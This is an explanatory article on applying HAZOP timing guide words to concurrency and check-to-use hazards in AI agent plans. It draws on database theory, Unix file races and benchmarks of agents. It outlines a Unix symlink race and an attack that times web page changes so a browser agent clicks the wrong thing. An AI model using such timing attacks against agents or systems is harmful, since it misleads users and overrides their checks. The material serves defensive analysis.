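# Timing, concurrency and interleaving hazards in AI agent plans

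## Guide words for time and order, and how AI agents carry out plans

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review in which a team examines each part of a design or procedure and asks how it could depart from what its designers intended. In *Risk Assessment*, a set of university slides on the method, Haugen and Rausand trace it to the chemical company ICI in 1963. It later spread from chemical plants to software and many kinds of complex operations. The team works from a short list of prompts called guide words, some of which cover steps that happen too early, too late, or out of order.

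Those timing prompts have a new use with AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that does a task by calling outside software, for instance to search files, edit code, book travel or change server settings. Its plan is the set of steps it proposes to take, in one sequence or in several parallel ones. As with a plant procedure, every step in a plan can be correct and the plan can still fail because of when the steps happen. In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of agents that combine many tools, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) name two core bottlenecks for long tasks in which agents change things: keeping the state of the world consistent, and managing faults that depend on which of several parallel actions takes effect first.

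### How a team reviews a procedure

The international standard for the method is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 2016. This second edition has a stability date of 2028, which means the responsible committee intends to leave the text unchanged until then.

In a HAZOP of a procedure, the team first divides the procedure into steps. The standard's term is "parts", and a part can be a step in a sequence as well as a pump or a pipe. The team judges how finely to divide the procedure. Under the standard, parts should be small where the system is complex or the risk is high, and can be larger elsewhere to save time. For each step, the team writes down the design intent, which is what the step should do and the range of behaviour that still counts as doing it. Haugen and Rausand add the step's boundary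 conditions, so that the team can question those too.

The team then takes one step, picks one of its properties (what goes in, what the step does to it, or where the result goes) and combines it with a guide word. The combination suggests a deviation, which is a way the step could depart from its intent. The standard's seven basic guide words are NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN. For the step "send the invoice to the customer", NO could mean that nobody sends it, PART OF could mean that a page is missing, and OTHER THAN could mean that the customer receives something else. The guide words and properties form a grid. Many cells are empty because not every combination makes sense, and the study leader normally decides in advance which cells the team will examine.

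For each credible deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what safeguards already exist. A secretary records the answers on a worksheet. The version in Haugen and Rausand has columns for the guide word, the deviation, possible causes, consequences, safeguards, required actions and the person responsible for those actions. They define safeguards broadly, to include alarms that reveal the deviation, control systems that compensate for it, measures that prevent it, trips that stop it from escalating, and relief valves that release pressure.

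According to the standard, guide words are meant to stimulate the imagination of people who know the system and make them less likely to skip something. The result therefore depends on the participants rather than on a calculation. It also depends on the description they work from, and the standard ties the value of a study to how complete and accurate that description is. This is a difficulty for agent plans, because an agent may well revise its plan while carrying it out.

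### Four words for time and order

Besides the seven basic guide words, the standard offers four for time and order, each defined in only a few words. EARLY and LATE are relative to clock time, and BEFORE and AFTER relate to order or sequence. To see the difference in a single step, suppose a maintenance plan has the line "at 22:00, once the backup has finished, delete last year's records", followed by a line that produces the monthly report.

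| Guide word | Refers to | Deviation it suggests for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| EARLY | Clock time | It starts at 21:00, while the evening shift is still using the records |
| LATE | Clock time | It starts at 09:00 the next morning and slows the database for everyone |
| BEFORE | Order or sequence | It starts while the backup is still running |
| AFTER | Order or sequence | It starts once the report has already counted the old records |

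A step can run on time but out of order. If the backup normally takes one hour but takes three tonight, a deletion at 22:00 is on schedule but runs before the backup has finished. A reviewer who asks only about EARLY and LATE would miss this. The whole plan can also run six hours late with its steps in the right order, which doesn't harm the backup but may cause problems for people who start work at nine.

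The cause in that example, a backup that runs too long, has no time word of its own, but MORE from the basic list covers it. MORE means a quantitative increase, and a step's duration is a quantity, so MORE applied to duration gives "too long" and LESS gives "too short". A table in *HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015), a chapter of an online textbook on risk assessment, lists MORE time as "too long/too late" and LESS time as "too short/too soon". Length and lateness are better kept separate because a step can start on time and last too long, or start late and last as long as it should, and the remedies differ. The usual safeguard for an action that lasts too long is a time limit. In its guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for details of any such "watchdogs" and gives the example of an alarm, or a halt to processing, when an action is not complete within 30 minutes.

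Haugen and Rausand also include FASTER and SLOWER among their additional guide words. The standard lets a team add its own, "provided they are identified before the examination commences". This condition makes sense because a team that thinks of a new word halfway through has already examined the first half of the steps without it. Adding words is useful for agent plans, since a team could decide beforehand to ask whether each step might happen TWICE, for example, or act on information that is OUT OF DATE.

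### Interference from other people's work

All of these words apply to one procedure at a time. In a real plant, several crews are usually at work, and people who review procedures noticed this long before anyone ran AI agents. An earlier set of slides, *HAZOP* (Rausand, 2005), lists alternative prompts for procedures, adapted from B. Kirwan. Most of them concern the text of the procedure, such as a step in the wrong place or wording that an operator could misread. But with one prompt, "Interference effects from others", reviewers consider whether other personnel doing simultaneous tasks, usually in the same place, are likely to affect how well someone follows the procedure.

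For software agents, "the same place" becomes the same files or the same database, and Kirwan's prompt carries over rather well. But it is narrower than agents need, because it is about how an operator performs when someone distracts them or gets in their way. Two agents can each follow their own procedure perfectly and still spoil the combined result.

The process industries have since developed a practice for managing this problem, known as simultaneous operations, or SIMOPs. The UK Ministry of Defence describes procedural HAZOP as widely used for such operations. *Simultaneous Operations (SIMOPs)*, a guide from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), tells companies to put the plans for separate jobs on a common schedule, find where they overlap, and look for harmful interactions. Many sites keep a grid that marks each pair of activities green if they may go ahead together, yellow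 if they need precautions, and red if they must not overlap. The work permit should list the activities in order and state what to do if one takes longer than expected. Where possible, the best remedy is to move one job to another day.

One accident in the guide combines "too long" with interference. In September 2020, two contractors were repairing the insides of two connected towers at a paper mill in Canton, North Carolina. The first crew was lining its tower with a flammable resin. On a cool night, the resin hardened more slowly than the crew expected and slid down the walls. The crew fetched an electric heat gun to speed up the hardening, without telling the mill or the other contractor. The gun fell into a bucket of resin and started a fire. The first crew escaped, but smoke spread into the second tower and killed workers there. A review of the resin job alone might have identified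 the slow hardening, but only a review of both jobs together would have considered the second crew.

### How an agent reads, generates and acts

Agents usually work in a loop. The language model produces some reasoning and names an action, the software around the model carries out the action, and the model receives the result as text before choosing the next action. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs code, receives the error message and uses it to decide on the next step. Each request to outside software is a tool call.

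*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordinating agents that work at the same time, divides tool calls into reads, which return a value, and writes, which change something outside the agent. It also describes each agent's private context, a record of instructions, calls and results that the system only ever adds to at the end. If a file changes after an agent reads it, the old value stays in the record, and the agent keeps treating it as current until it reads the file again or receives a message about the change. A value that an agent still relies on after it has changed in the world is called a stale read.

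How likely that is depends on how long the agent takes between reading and acting. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models each operation of an agent as three phases. In the read phase, the agent takes in the values it needs and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, the model works out what to write and which tools to call. In the write phase, the changes take effect. The generation phase lasts from seconds to minutes, and during that time nothing normally prevents the values from changing or checks them again. Database transactions have a similar structure, but Lyu and colleagues put a typical one at the scale of milliseconds, which leaves far less time for anything to change between reading and writing.

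Khan illustrates the cycle with a travel booking. One agent reads "14 June" as the trip date from a record that several agents share and spends a few seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th, a week too early, even though the software has worked correctly at every level. Khan constructed this scenario from a published design and does not present it as a real incident, so it shows how the failure can happen but is not evidence of how often it does. The interval between checking a condition and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Programmers call a fault in that interval "time-of-check to time-of-use", or TOCTOU.

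### Calls that return early, and agents that start other agents

In the plain loop, the agent waits for each call to finish, which is slow if the call runs a long test or queries a sluggish service. An asynchronous call avoids the wait by returning before its work is finished, so the agent can keep working in the meantime. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) credits Gim and colleagues (2024) with a method that lets a model work on later tool calls while earlier ones execute. *AsyncTool* (2026) simulates a response delay for each tool and tests whether the agent uses the idle time to advance its other tasks.

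The gain in speed makes it harder to tell what happened when. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) points out that the software may be doing several things at once while the model still receives a single sequence of text, with results placed in the order they arrive. Suppose an agent starts a slow call and then a fast one. The fast result appears first in the record, but the order of arrival does not show which call took effect first. A person reading the record afterwards could easily assume that the fast call did.

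Agents can also delegate work to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a task, often at the same time as others. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, noted in March that coding agents now widely support this pattern. One example is Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's documentation for the product as of November 2026, a subagent that Claude starts from the main conversation runs in the background by default. Up to 20 subagents can run at once by default, and they can start subagents of their own, up to three layers deep. When a background subagent finishes, its result reaches the main conversation as a notification in a later turn.

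The same documentation describes two other defaults that affect timing. First, each subagent starts with a fresh context, without the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read, except for a variant that inherits the whole conversation. Most subagents receive a snapshot of the code repository taken when they start, which goes out of date as soon as others make edits. Second, a subagent works in the main conversation's current directory unless the user or the main agent asks for an isolated copy of the repository. Without that request, twenty agents may be reading and editing the same files.

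Those files are shared state, which means any files, records, services or memory that more than one agent or person can read or change. A companion page from Anthropic advises using separate copies when tasks touch the same files. For the "agent teams" feature, which does not give each agent a copy, the page advises dividing the work so that each agent owns different files. This advice is sound for files, but Lyu and colleagues observe that a production database or a running cluster of servers often cannot be copied.

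### Terms for things that happen at the same time

Software engineers used the term "interleaving" before AI agents existed. It means one particular order in which the steps of several parallel sequences happen. When two people cook from two recipes in one kitchen, each follows their own recipe, but neither recipe determines whether the soup goes on before the bread comes out. Even short plans allow many interleavings.

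A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of several unsynchronised events happens first. For example, two housemates each see an empty fridge in the morning and plan to buy milk. They end up with one carton if the first gets home with hers before the second passes the shop, and two if she doesn't. Neither has forgotten anything. Race conditions are hard to find by testing because the events usually happen in a harmless order. One common result is a lost update, in which an agent overwrites a change it had not seen, as when two people edit their own copies of a letter and the second to save wipes out the first one's corrections.

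An action is atomic if the system carries it out as one unit, so that nothing else can happen in the middle. A bank transfer should be atomic, because otherwise somebody could look at both accounts when the money is in neither.

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, as with pressing the call button of a lift. Lyu and colleagues apply the same distinction to tool calls. An agent can repeat a call that sets a configuration value to "on" without harm, but repeating a call that creates a new entry produces a second entry. An agent can undo some unwanted actions by compensation, a later action that reverses an earlier one, such as cancelling a booking. Khan mentions outgoing e-mails and payments as effects that nobody can simply take back.

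A case that Lyu and colleagues measured on a live cluster illustrates several of these terms. The cluster ran Kubernetes, a system for managing software services across many machines. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of the three, called geo, using whatever version geo was running at the time. Agent A listed the services and found the three bad ones. At 4.5 seconds agent B read geo's version, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy from it. At 8.2 seconds agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success. The trial copy stayed on the bad version, and no alarm went off because the copy was not yet taking traffic.

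The bad copy would not have survived if either agent had finished before the other began. If A had run first, B would have copied a repaired service. If B had run first, A would have found the bad copy in its search and repaired it too. A parallel run is serializable if it has the same result as running the agents one after another in some order. This run's result matches neither order, so it was not serializable. Dividing up the work would not have helped, because the agents already wrote to different services. A repaired existing ones, and B only created a new one.

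A reviewer who applies the four time words to each plan separately will find little here, because neither plan had a clock time to miss and both agents took their steps in the order their tasks required. The deviation appears when the reviewer applies BEFORE and AFTER across the two plans and asks what happens if B reads the version before A repairs it, and if B creates its copy after A has made its list.

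## Why a list of steps does not fix the order of events

A reviewer who applies BEFORE or AFTER to a step compares it with its intended place in a sequence. This works for a single procedure because its author chose the sequence. When two agents work at once, each agent's own steps have an intended order, but usually nobody has decided whether step 3 of one plan should come before or after step 2 of the other, so both orders are allowed. If one of those orders does damage, a reviewer who looks only for departures from intent will miss it, because no step has departed from its intent.

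Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example from programming. Agent A reads a file of shared helper functions and starts writing new code that uses one of them. While A is still working, agent B tidies up the file and renames that function. A's finished code then calls a function that no longer exists, although both agents did their tasks correctly. In the paper's model, each agent's own actions are ordered, but the actions of different agents can overlap in time. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the long generation phase, during which other agents can change the same files several times.

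### What "happened before" means

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport worked out how to describe order in such systems long before AI agents existed. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered separate processes that communicate by sending messages, and defined "happened before" with three rules:

- If two events belong to the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
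- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are concurrent if these rules put neither one before the other, which means that neither could have influenced the other. The relation is a partial order because it ranks some pairs of events but not others. When someone gets dressed, for example, socks go on before shoes and a shirt before a jacket, but the socks and the shirt can go on in either order.

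Suppose a main agent starts two subagents and waits for both to report back. Starting a subagent sends it a message, and its report is a message in return. So everything the main agent did before starting them happens before all of their steps, and everything it does after receiving both reports happens after those steps. If the subagents exchange no messages and share nothing, every step of one is concurrent with every step of the other.

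If one subagent reads what another has written to a shared file, the write happened before the read in that run. But unless the plan makes the reader wait, the read may come first in the next run. When reviewing a plan, it is therefore safest to count one step as before another only if something forces that order in every run.

Adding clocks or step numbers does not fix the order of events. Lamport showed how to number all the events so that the numbers never contradict the "happened before" relation, using an arbitrary rule to break ties. Different clocks and tie-breaking rules produce different sequences, and the events themselves determine only the partial order. Similarly, a document that lists the steps of two parallel agents from 1 to 10 shows one possible sequence, but nothing makes step 6 wait for step 5 if they belong to different agents.

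### How many orders there are

If k agents have n₁, n₂, … nₖ steps, and no agent waits for another, the number of possible interleavings is

(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × nₖ!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For two agents with five steps each, imagine ten empty slots in a row. Once someone has chosen the five slots for agent A, everything else follows, because each agent's own steps must stay in order. There are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose. A third agent with five steps raises the number to 756,756.

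The formula treats every step as atomic, but agents' steps often aren't. If each step consists of a read and a later write, two agents with five steps each have ten events each, and the number of possible orders rises from 252 to 184,756. Making one agent wait for the other reduces the number. With atomic steps, if agent B can't start its third step until agent A has finished its third, only 126 of the 252 orders remain.

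Many of these orders lead to the same result. For example, it makes no difference which of two agents reads an unchanging file first. The hard part is finding the few differences in order that change the result.

### The Kubernetes run, second by second

Lyu and colleagues measured two agents working on a Kubernetes cluster, in a run short enough to examine completely. The repair task came from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's collection of tasks on live services. Lyu and colleagues wrote the copying task themselves so that it would collide with the repair. The run therefore shows that real agents can fail in this way on a real cluster, but not how often they do.

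Agent B was preparing to try out a copy of a service on a small share of live traffic (a canary release) at the next release window.

| Time in seconds | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update is in place | Three services run the bad version |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services | A plans to repair those three |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's version | B plans to copy the bad version |
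| 6.1 | B creates the trial copy | A's list now lacks a fourth bad service |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services | B's record of geo's version is now out of date |

The agents finished after 31.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when they ran one after the other.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every read returned the current state and every write was still justified when the agent made it. This is true of the steps in the table but a bit too strong for the run as a whole. A's closing check listed the new copy, but A judged it to be outside the incident. A more careful agent might have noticed that a fourth service was running the bad version. Still, a closing check helps only if it comes after the other agent's last change, and the two plans did not guarantee that order.

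Leaving the closing check aside, each agent has two steps that matter: A lists and repairs, and B reads and creates. Four steps allow only six interleavings:

| Order of steps | Version of the trial copy at the end |
|---|---|
| A lists, A repairs, B reads, B creates | Good |
| B reads, B creates, A lists, A repairs | Good |
| A lists, B reads, B creates, A repairs (the measured run) | Bad |
| A lists, B reads, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
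| B reads, A lists, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, B creates, A repairs | Bad |

Only the two serial orders are safe. The orders are not equally likely, so the failure does not necessarily happen two times in three. If B starts ten minutes after A, the first order is almost certain.

### What a review of each plan would find

Now suppose that a team reviews the two plans separately. For each step, the four time words suggest the following deviations:

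| Step | EARLY | LATE | BEFORE | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lists the services | The faulty update is still spreading, so the list is too short | The repair starts late | Nothing precedes this step in A's plan | A repairs services without knowing which are bad |
| A repairs three services | No set time | Users have the bad version for longer | A has no list yet and must guess | A's closing check comes first and finds the faults still there |
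| B reads geo's version | No set time | B misses the release window | Nothing precedes this step in B's plan | B creates the copy without knowing the version |
| B creates the trial copy | No set time | B misses the release window | B has no version to copy yet | The release window opens before the copy exists |

These are reasonable worksheet entries, but none of them happened. An imaginative reviewer could still come close if EARLY led them to wonder whether geo could change between B's read and the release. But that question is about what somebody else does to geo, and B's plan does not mention anyone else.

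The seven basic guide words do no better. The team would use NO to ask whether B creates nothing, MORE to ask whether A repairs healthy services too, and LESS to ask whether A repairs only two services. They would use AS WELL AS to ask whether B also sends live traffic to the copy, and REVERSE to ask whether A replaces a good version with the bad one. PART OF would lead them to ask whether A's list leaves out a bad service. This resembles the actual outcome, but the list was complete when A made it. OTHER THAN would lead them to ask whether B copies a version other than geo's, but the problem arose because B copied geo's version exactly.

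One objection is that the team defined the intent too narrowly. If it had recorded an intent for both plans together, such as "when both agents have finished, the trial copy runs the same good version as geo", the final state would clearly be a deviation. HAZOP has a place for such an intent. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, recommends "global nodes", extra entries for the whole process, because a team that examines one part at a time can miss scenarios with causes in several parts. Its *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* also lists multiple and compound deviations among the method's weak points.

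The objection is a good one, and a team should write down the joint intent. But a joint intent only describes what a bad result looks like, so the team still has to find out how the agents could produce one. Combining deviations from the two worksheets would not help, because this run had none. The team needs a way to tell which differences in order can change the result.

### Conflicts and the precedence graph

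Database engineers solved much of this problem decades ago. *Serializability Theory*, a chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's database textbook (1987), models each program run as a series of reads and writes called a transaction. Here, an agent's whole task counts as one transaction. Two operations conflict if they use the same data item and at least one of them is a write. The result depends only on the order of conflicting operations, because swapping two operations that do not conflict leaves it unchanged.

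A precedence graph shows whether a run is conflict-serializable. The graph has a point for each agent and, for every two conflicting operations by different agents, an arrow from the agent that acted first to the other. The run is conflict-serializable if the graph has no cycle, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from an agent back to itself.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that the test is correct. An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any serial order that gives the same result. If there is no cycle, the agents can be put in a serial order where every arrow points forwards. If there is a cycle, no such order exists, because some agent would have to come before itself.

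In the Kubernetes run, each of A's two steps can meet each of B's two steps, so there are four pairs to check:

| Pair of steps | Shared item | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| A lists, B reads | geo's version | No, both only read |
| A lists, B creates | The set of services | Yes |
| A repairs, B reads | geo's version | Yes |
| A repairs, B creates | None, they write to different services | No |

A listed the services before B added one, so an arrow runs from A to B. B read geo's version before A changed it, so another arrow runs from B back to A. The two arrows form a cycle, so the run is not conflict-serializable.

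The result depends on what the reviewer counts as an item. The reviewer has to count A's list as a read of the whole set of services, including any that do not exist yet. If the reviewer counts only individual existing services as items, they will find no conflict between the list and the new copy. The graph then has only one arrow, from B to A, and the run passes the test when it should fail.

The cycle test can also raise false alarms. Suppose agent 1 sets a page's colour, agent 2 sets its colour and then its size, agent 1 sets the size, and agent 3 sets the size again. The colour conflict gives an arrow from 1 to 2, and the size conflict gives one from 2 to 1, which completes a cycle. But the page ends up with agent 2's colour and agent 3's size, as if the agents had run in the order 1, 2, 3. Engineers accept these false alarms because the cycle test is quick, whereas nobody knows an efficient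 general test for serializability in the wider sense.

Agents often search a whole code repository or list every service, and most of what they read has no bearing on their next action. This causes further false alarms under Bernstein and colleagues' assumption that whatever a transaction writes may depend on everything it has read so far. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent reads a file and another then adds a line of log text to it. The two operations conflict by definition, but the change doesn't affect the first agent's plan.

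More seriously, the test accepts any serial order. If one agent creates a database table and another fills it, running the second agent first is still a serial order, but it fails because the table doesn't exist yet. Lyu and colleagues assume that tasks succeed in either order and treat exceptions as specification mistakes. These mistakes matter just as much to a reviewer, so for each conflict the team should also ask whether the plan needs a particular order and what enforces it.

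### Why reviewers can work in pairs

Every arrow in the graph comes from two steps by two different agents. A team can therefore find all the possible arrows by looking at pairs of steps, without going through whole interleavings. Three agents with five steps each form three pairs of agents, and each pair of agents has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of steps, so there are 75 in all. The number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of orders:

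| Agents with five steps each | Possible orders | Cross-agent pairs of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | 25 |
| 3 | 756,756 | 75 |
| 4 | 11,732,745,024 | 150 |

At a minute each, a team would need an hour and a quarter to check the 75 pairs, and about six years of forty-hour weeks to check the 756,756 orders. Many pairs need less than a minute, because the team can drop any pair whose steps share no items or only read the ones they share. For each remaining pair, the team asks what happens if either step comes first.

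But the team cannot judge each pair of steps separately. In the Kubernetes case, B can safely read geo's version before A repairs it, as long as A lists the services after B has created the copy, because A would then find the bad copy and repair it. The damage occurs only if B reads the version before A repairs it and A lists the services before B creates the copy, so it depends on the order of all four steps. A team should therefore consider all the conflicts between two agents together.

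Evidence from ordinary software suggests that checking two agents and a few steps at a time would catch most faults. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs, which are faults in how parallel parts of a program work together. They chose the bugs at random from the bug reports of four large programs: the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the Mozilla browser suite and the office suite OpenOffice. The sample contained 31 deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait forever for each other or for themselves, and 74 concurrency bugs of other kinds.

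For each bug, Lu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of operations whose order guarantees that the fault appears. In 101 of the 105 cases, this set involved no more than two threads (parallel sequences within a program), even though some of the programs run hundreds of threads at once. Heavy use makes such faults more likely because it increases the chance that two threads hit the bad order.

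About 92% of the bugs needed at most four operations. Of the 74 that were not deadlocks, 22 needed two operations, 33 needed three, 12 needed four, and 7 needed more. Checking single pairs of steps is therefore not enough. Together with the 101 cases, these figures support reviewing two agents at a time, with up to four of their steps in view, as the Kubernetes case required.

The figures also support asking about intended order separately. In 24 of the 74 cases, the programmers assumed that one operation would always come before another, but nothing in the program enforced that order.

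More recently, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different program, the core of the Linux operating system. In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, they report that 197 of the 200 bugs they examined needed no more than two threads. But they did not count interrupts as threads. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor drop its current work and deal with the device first, and 27.5% of the bugs appeared only when one arrived. Some of the "two-thread" bugs therefore involved three things happening at once. For agents, the nearest equivalents are probably a late result from an asynchronous call and a new instruction from the user. A review of two agents should include these as separate events.

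These studies cover conventional programs, and mostly bugs that were already reported, understood and fixed, so complicated faults may be under-represented. The evidence for AI agents is thinner, and researchers disagree about how to read it. Yang and colleagues cite a catalogue in which 36.9% of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", a category they attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan regards such misalignment as a different kind of failure, one of reasoning and coordination, and argues that timing faults are largely missing from existing catalogues because current tests rarely make agents compete for the same data. Khan's reading is safer, since agents can misunderstand each other without a timing problem. So nobody yet knows whether two agents would also account for 96% of timing faults in agent plans.

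### Faults that no two agents produce alone

Three agents can form a cycle of conflicts even if any two of them would be safe together. Suppose agent A reads a price list and then writes a budget, agent B reads the budget and then writes a schedule, and agent C reads the schedule and then writes the price list. If all three read before any of them writes, each works from an old document. In a serial order, at least one agent would have seen another's new version, so the result is not serializable. Yet any two of these agents have only one conflict, over the one document they share, and a single conflict cannot form a cycle. A team that checks only pairs of agents will therefore miss the problem. Finding it takes little extra work, because the team already has all the conflicts and only needs to put them into one graph and look for longer cycles. Lu and colleagues examined a similar deadlock,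 in which three threads each waited for something that the next one held.

Other faults depend on the number of agents and would not appear in a graph of conflicts. MySQL once had a monitor that shut down the server if any thread waited too long for access to data, on the assumption that the server had hung. With 2,048 threads, long waits were normal, and the server kept crashing. Twenty subagents that call the same slow service could time out in a similar way, even if any two of them would run without trouble.

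A review also cannot catch conflicts with people or programs that it leaves out. One Mozilla bug appeared only when a separate program changed the same file at the same time. For an agent plan, the review might leave out a colleague who edits the database by hand or a nightly clean-up job. The team can list everyone and everything that may write to the shared state and treat each as another agent in the review.

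Finally, a step may touch more than its description suggests. Lyu and colleagues point out that a single command to a Kubernetes cluster can trigger other changes that the command does not name. A team that does not know about those changes will mark a pair of steps as touching nothing in common.

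## Checks and approvals that are out of date when the action happens

Timing faults can occur even with a single agent, because a colleague, a nightly job or a web page that is still loading can change what the agent has read while it is deciding what to do. Long before AI agents existed, security researchers studied this gap between check and use in programs that open files.

### A file name that changes its meaning

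Bishop and Dilger (1996) give a Unix example in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. A program with full administrative privileges has to save data in an ordinary user's file. Because the program could write to any file on the machine, it first checks whether the user may write to this one. If so, it opens the file and writes the data.

The program's requests to check and open the file both use its name, /tmp/X, and the system looks up the name each time. Between the two requests, the user deletes /tmp/X and creates a link with the same name that points to the system's password file. The program therefore checks a harmless file but opens the password file. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

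Bishop and Dilger separate two conditions for harm. The "programming condition" holds if a program has an interval between two events and the second relies on what the first established. The "environmental condition" holds if an attacker can change what the first event established during that interval. If /tmp/X were in a directory the attacker could not alter, the interval would still exist but nobody could exploit it. A reviewer can see the first condition in the text of a plan, but has to know who and what else can reach the same files or services to judge the second.

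Unix programs have a partial remedy. When a program opens a file, the system gives it a descriptor, which refers directly to that file and which no other process can redirect. Later requests made through the descriptor reach the same file, even if the name now refers to a different one. Agents mostly work with names, such as "the main branch", "the latest release" or "the button at this position", and the outside software looks up what the name refers to when the call arrives.

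### LATE, measured from the check

A team that applies LATE will normally compare a step with its schedule. The steps in the Unix example have no schedule, and they happen in the right order. The second request is late only because the check is out of date by the time the request is made.

Suppose an agent checks at 17:00 that nobody is using a test database and deletes it at 22:00, as scheduled. By then the check is five hours old, and a colleague may have started an overnight test at 18:00. A deletion that runs a day behind schedule, however, does no harm if the agent checks again just before it.

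Before the study begins, a team can add "LATE since the check" to its guide words. For each action that changes something, the team asks which earlier reading the action relies on, how old that reading could be, who could change the facts in the meantime, and what would stop the action if the facts had changed.

A longer gap between check and action makes a relevant change more likely. If such changes happen at random, r times an hour on average, the chance of at least one in a gap of g hours is 1 − e^(−rg). For a record that changes once an hour on average, the chance is 0.05% in a gap of 1.7 seconds, 15% in ten minutes and 98% in four hours. Real changes are less evenly spread, since most people edit records during working hours. The formula also doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose when to make a change.

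### How many agent tasks contain the gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the gap between check and action in everyday tasks. They started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent works with a simulated bank, a Slack workspace, travel bookings, or office e-mail and calendars. Each user task comes with a ground-truth sequence, a list of the tool calls that complete it.

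TOCTOU-Bench has 66 tasks. It excludes tasks that test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and tasks with fewer than two tool calls. The researchers read each task's user request and ground-truth sequence of tool calls. They labelled the task vulnerable if an early call reads something that a later call assumes has not changed, and a change could break that assumption. 56 of the 66 tasks, or 85%, got this label.

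In the Slack tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the first and second calls of a vulnerable pair, with a spread of 0.90 seconds either way. The gap may differ in the other three settings and with models that reason for longer before they act.

In Bishop and Dilger's terms, the labels record the programming condition and leave the environmental one open, so the 85% is not a failure rate. For example, an agent that reads a bill from a file and then pays it relies on the file staying the same, but people seldom edit a saved bill. The labels also don't account for duration, so a one-second gap counts the same as an overnight one.

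A ground-truth sequence is also only one way to do the task. An agent might instead read the record again before acting, or act on a much older reading. Lilienthal and Hong partly addressed this by labelling the plans that GPT-4o produced for the same 66 tasks, and found the fault in 55 of them. So the ground-truth sequences were a fair guide for that model.

The labels depend on human judgement about what each request means. Software that used only the tool descriptions found only a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. The benchmark also leaves out tasks with a single call, so it misses cases in which a person does the checking, for example when a user looks at a calendar and then tells an agent to book Tuesday.

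### Web pages that change before the click

A check can also go out of date within a single step. A browser agent looks at a page, decides what to click and then clicks, but the page may change before the click. On the Forbes home page, for instance, an advertisement can load over the spot the agent has chosen. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases of this kind. Nine used pages that the researchers built to change on a fixed schedule while the agent was choosing an action, and five used real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets.

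The cases cover three kinds of change. In some, the layout changes, as when a rotating banner replaces advertisement A with advertisement B. In others, a value changes but the layout stays the same. For example, an agent is asked to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks the purchase button, which hasn't moved. In the third kind, something expires, such as a one-time password.

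Seven of the agents click at screen coordinates. The other three select page elements directly, so their clicks either reach the intended button or fail.

| What changes | Cases | Failures by the seven agents that use screen positions | Failures by the three agents that use page elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | 35 of 35 | 0 of 15 |
| Values | 7 | 49 of 49 | 21 of 21 |
| Expiry | 2 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

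Selecting page elements protects an agent when a button moves but not when a price changes. The near-total failure in the other cases is mainly due to the test design, because the researchers timed their test pages to change between the agent reading the page and acting on it. The results show that none of these agents reliably checks the page again before acting, but they don't show how often this would cause errors on ordinary pages.

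Two of the real-site cases are also harsher than others. They ask for the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin and count an answer as a failure if the price has moved since the agent read it. A person reading the price aloud would often fail too. When a one-time password expires, the site rejects it, so the likely result is a delay or several retries rather than a wrong purchase.

Jiang and colleagues propose fixing this by monitoring the page while the agent chooses its next action. Their software records changes to the page's content, structure and layout. Just before the click, it checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The share of cases with a failure fell from 100% to 0%. Instructing the agent to be careful about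 page updates made no measurable difference.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the agent's last look at the page and its click. The researchers tested whether an attacker could hit that window in two sets of 1,000 trials, using an agent that usually thought for 10 to 15 seconds. The attack succeeded twice when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and three times when it changed at a random moment in the 10-to-15-second range. The risk to one user is small, but at those rates a site that receives 10,000 agent visits a day could expect 20 or 30 successes daily.

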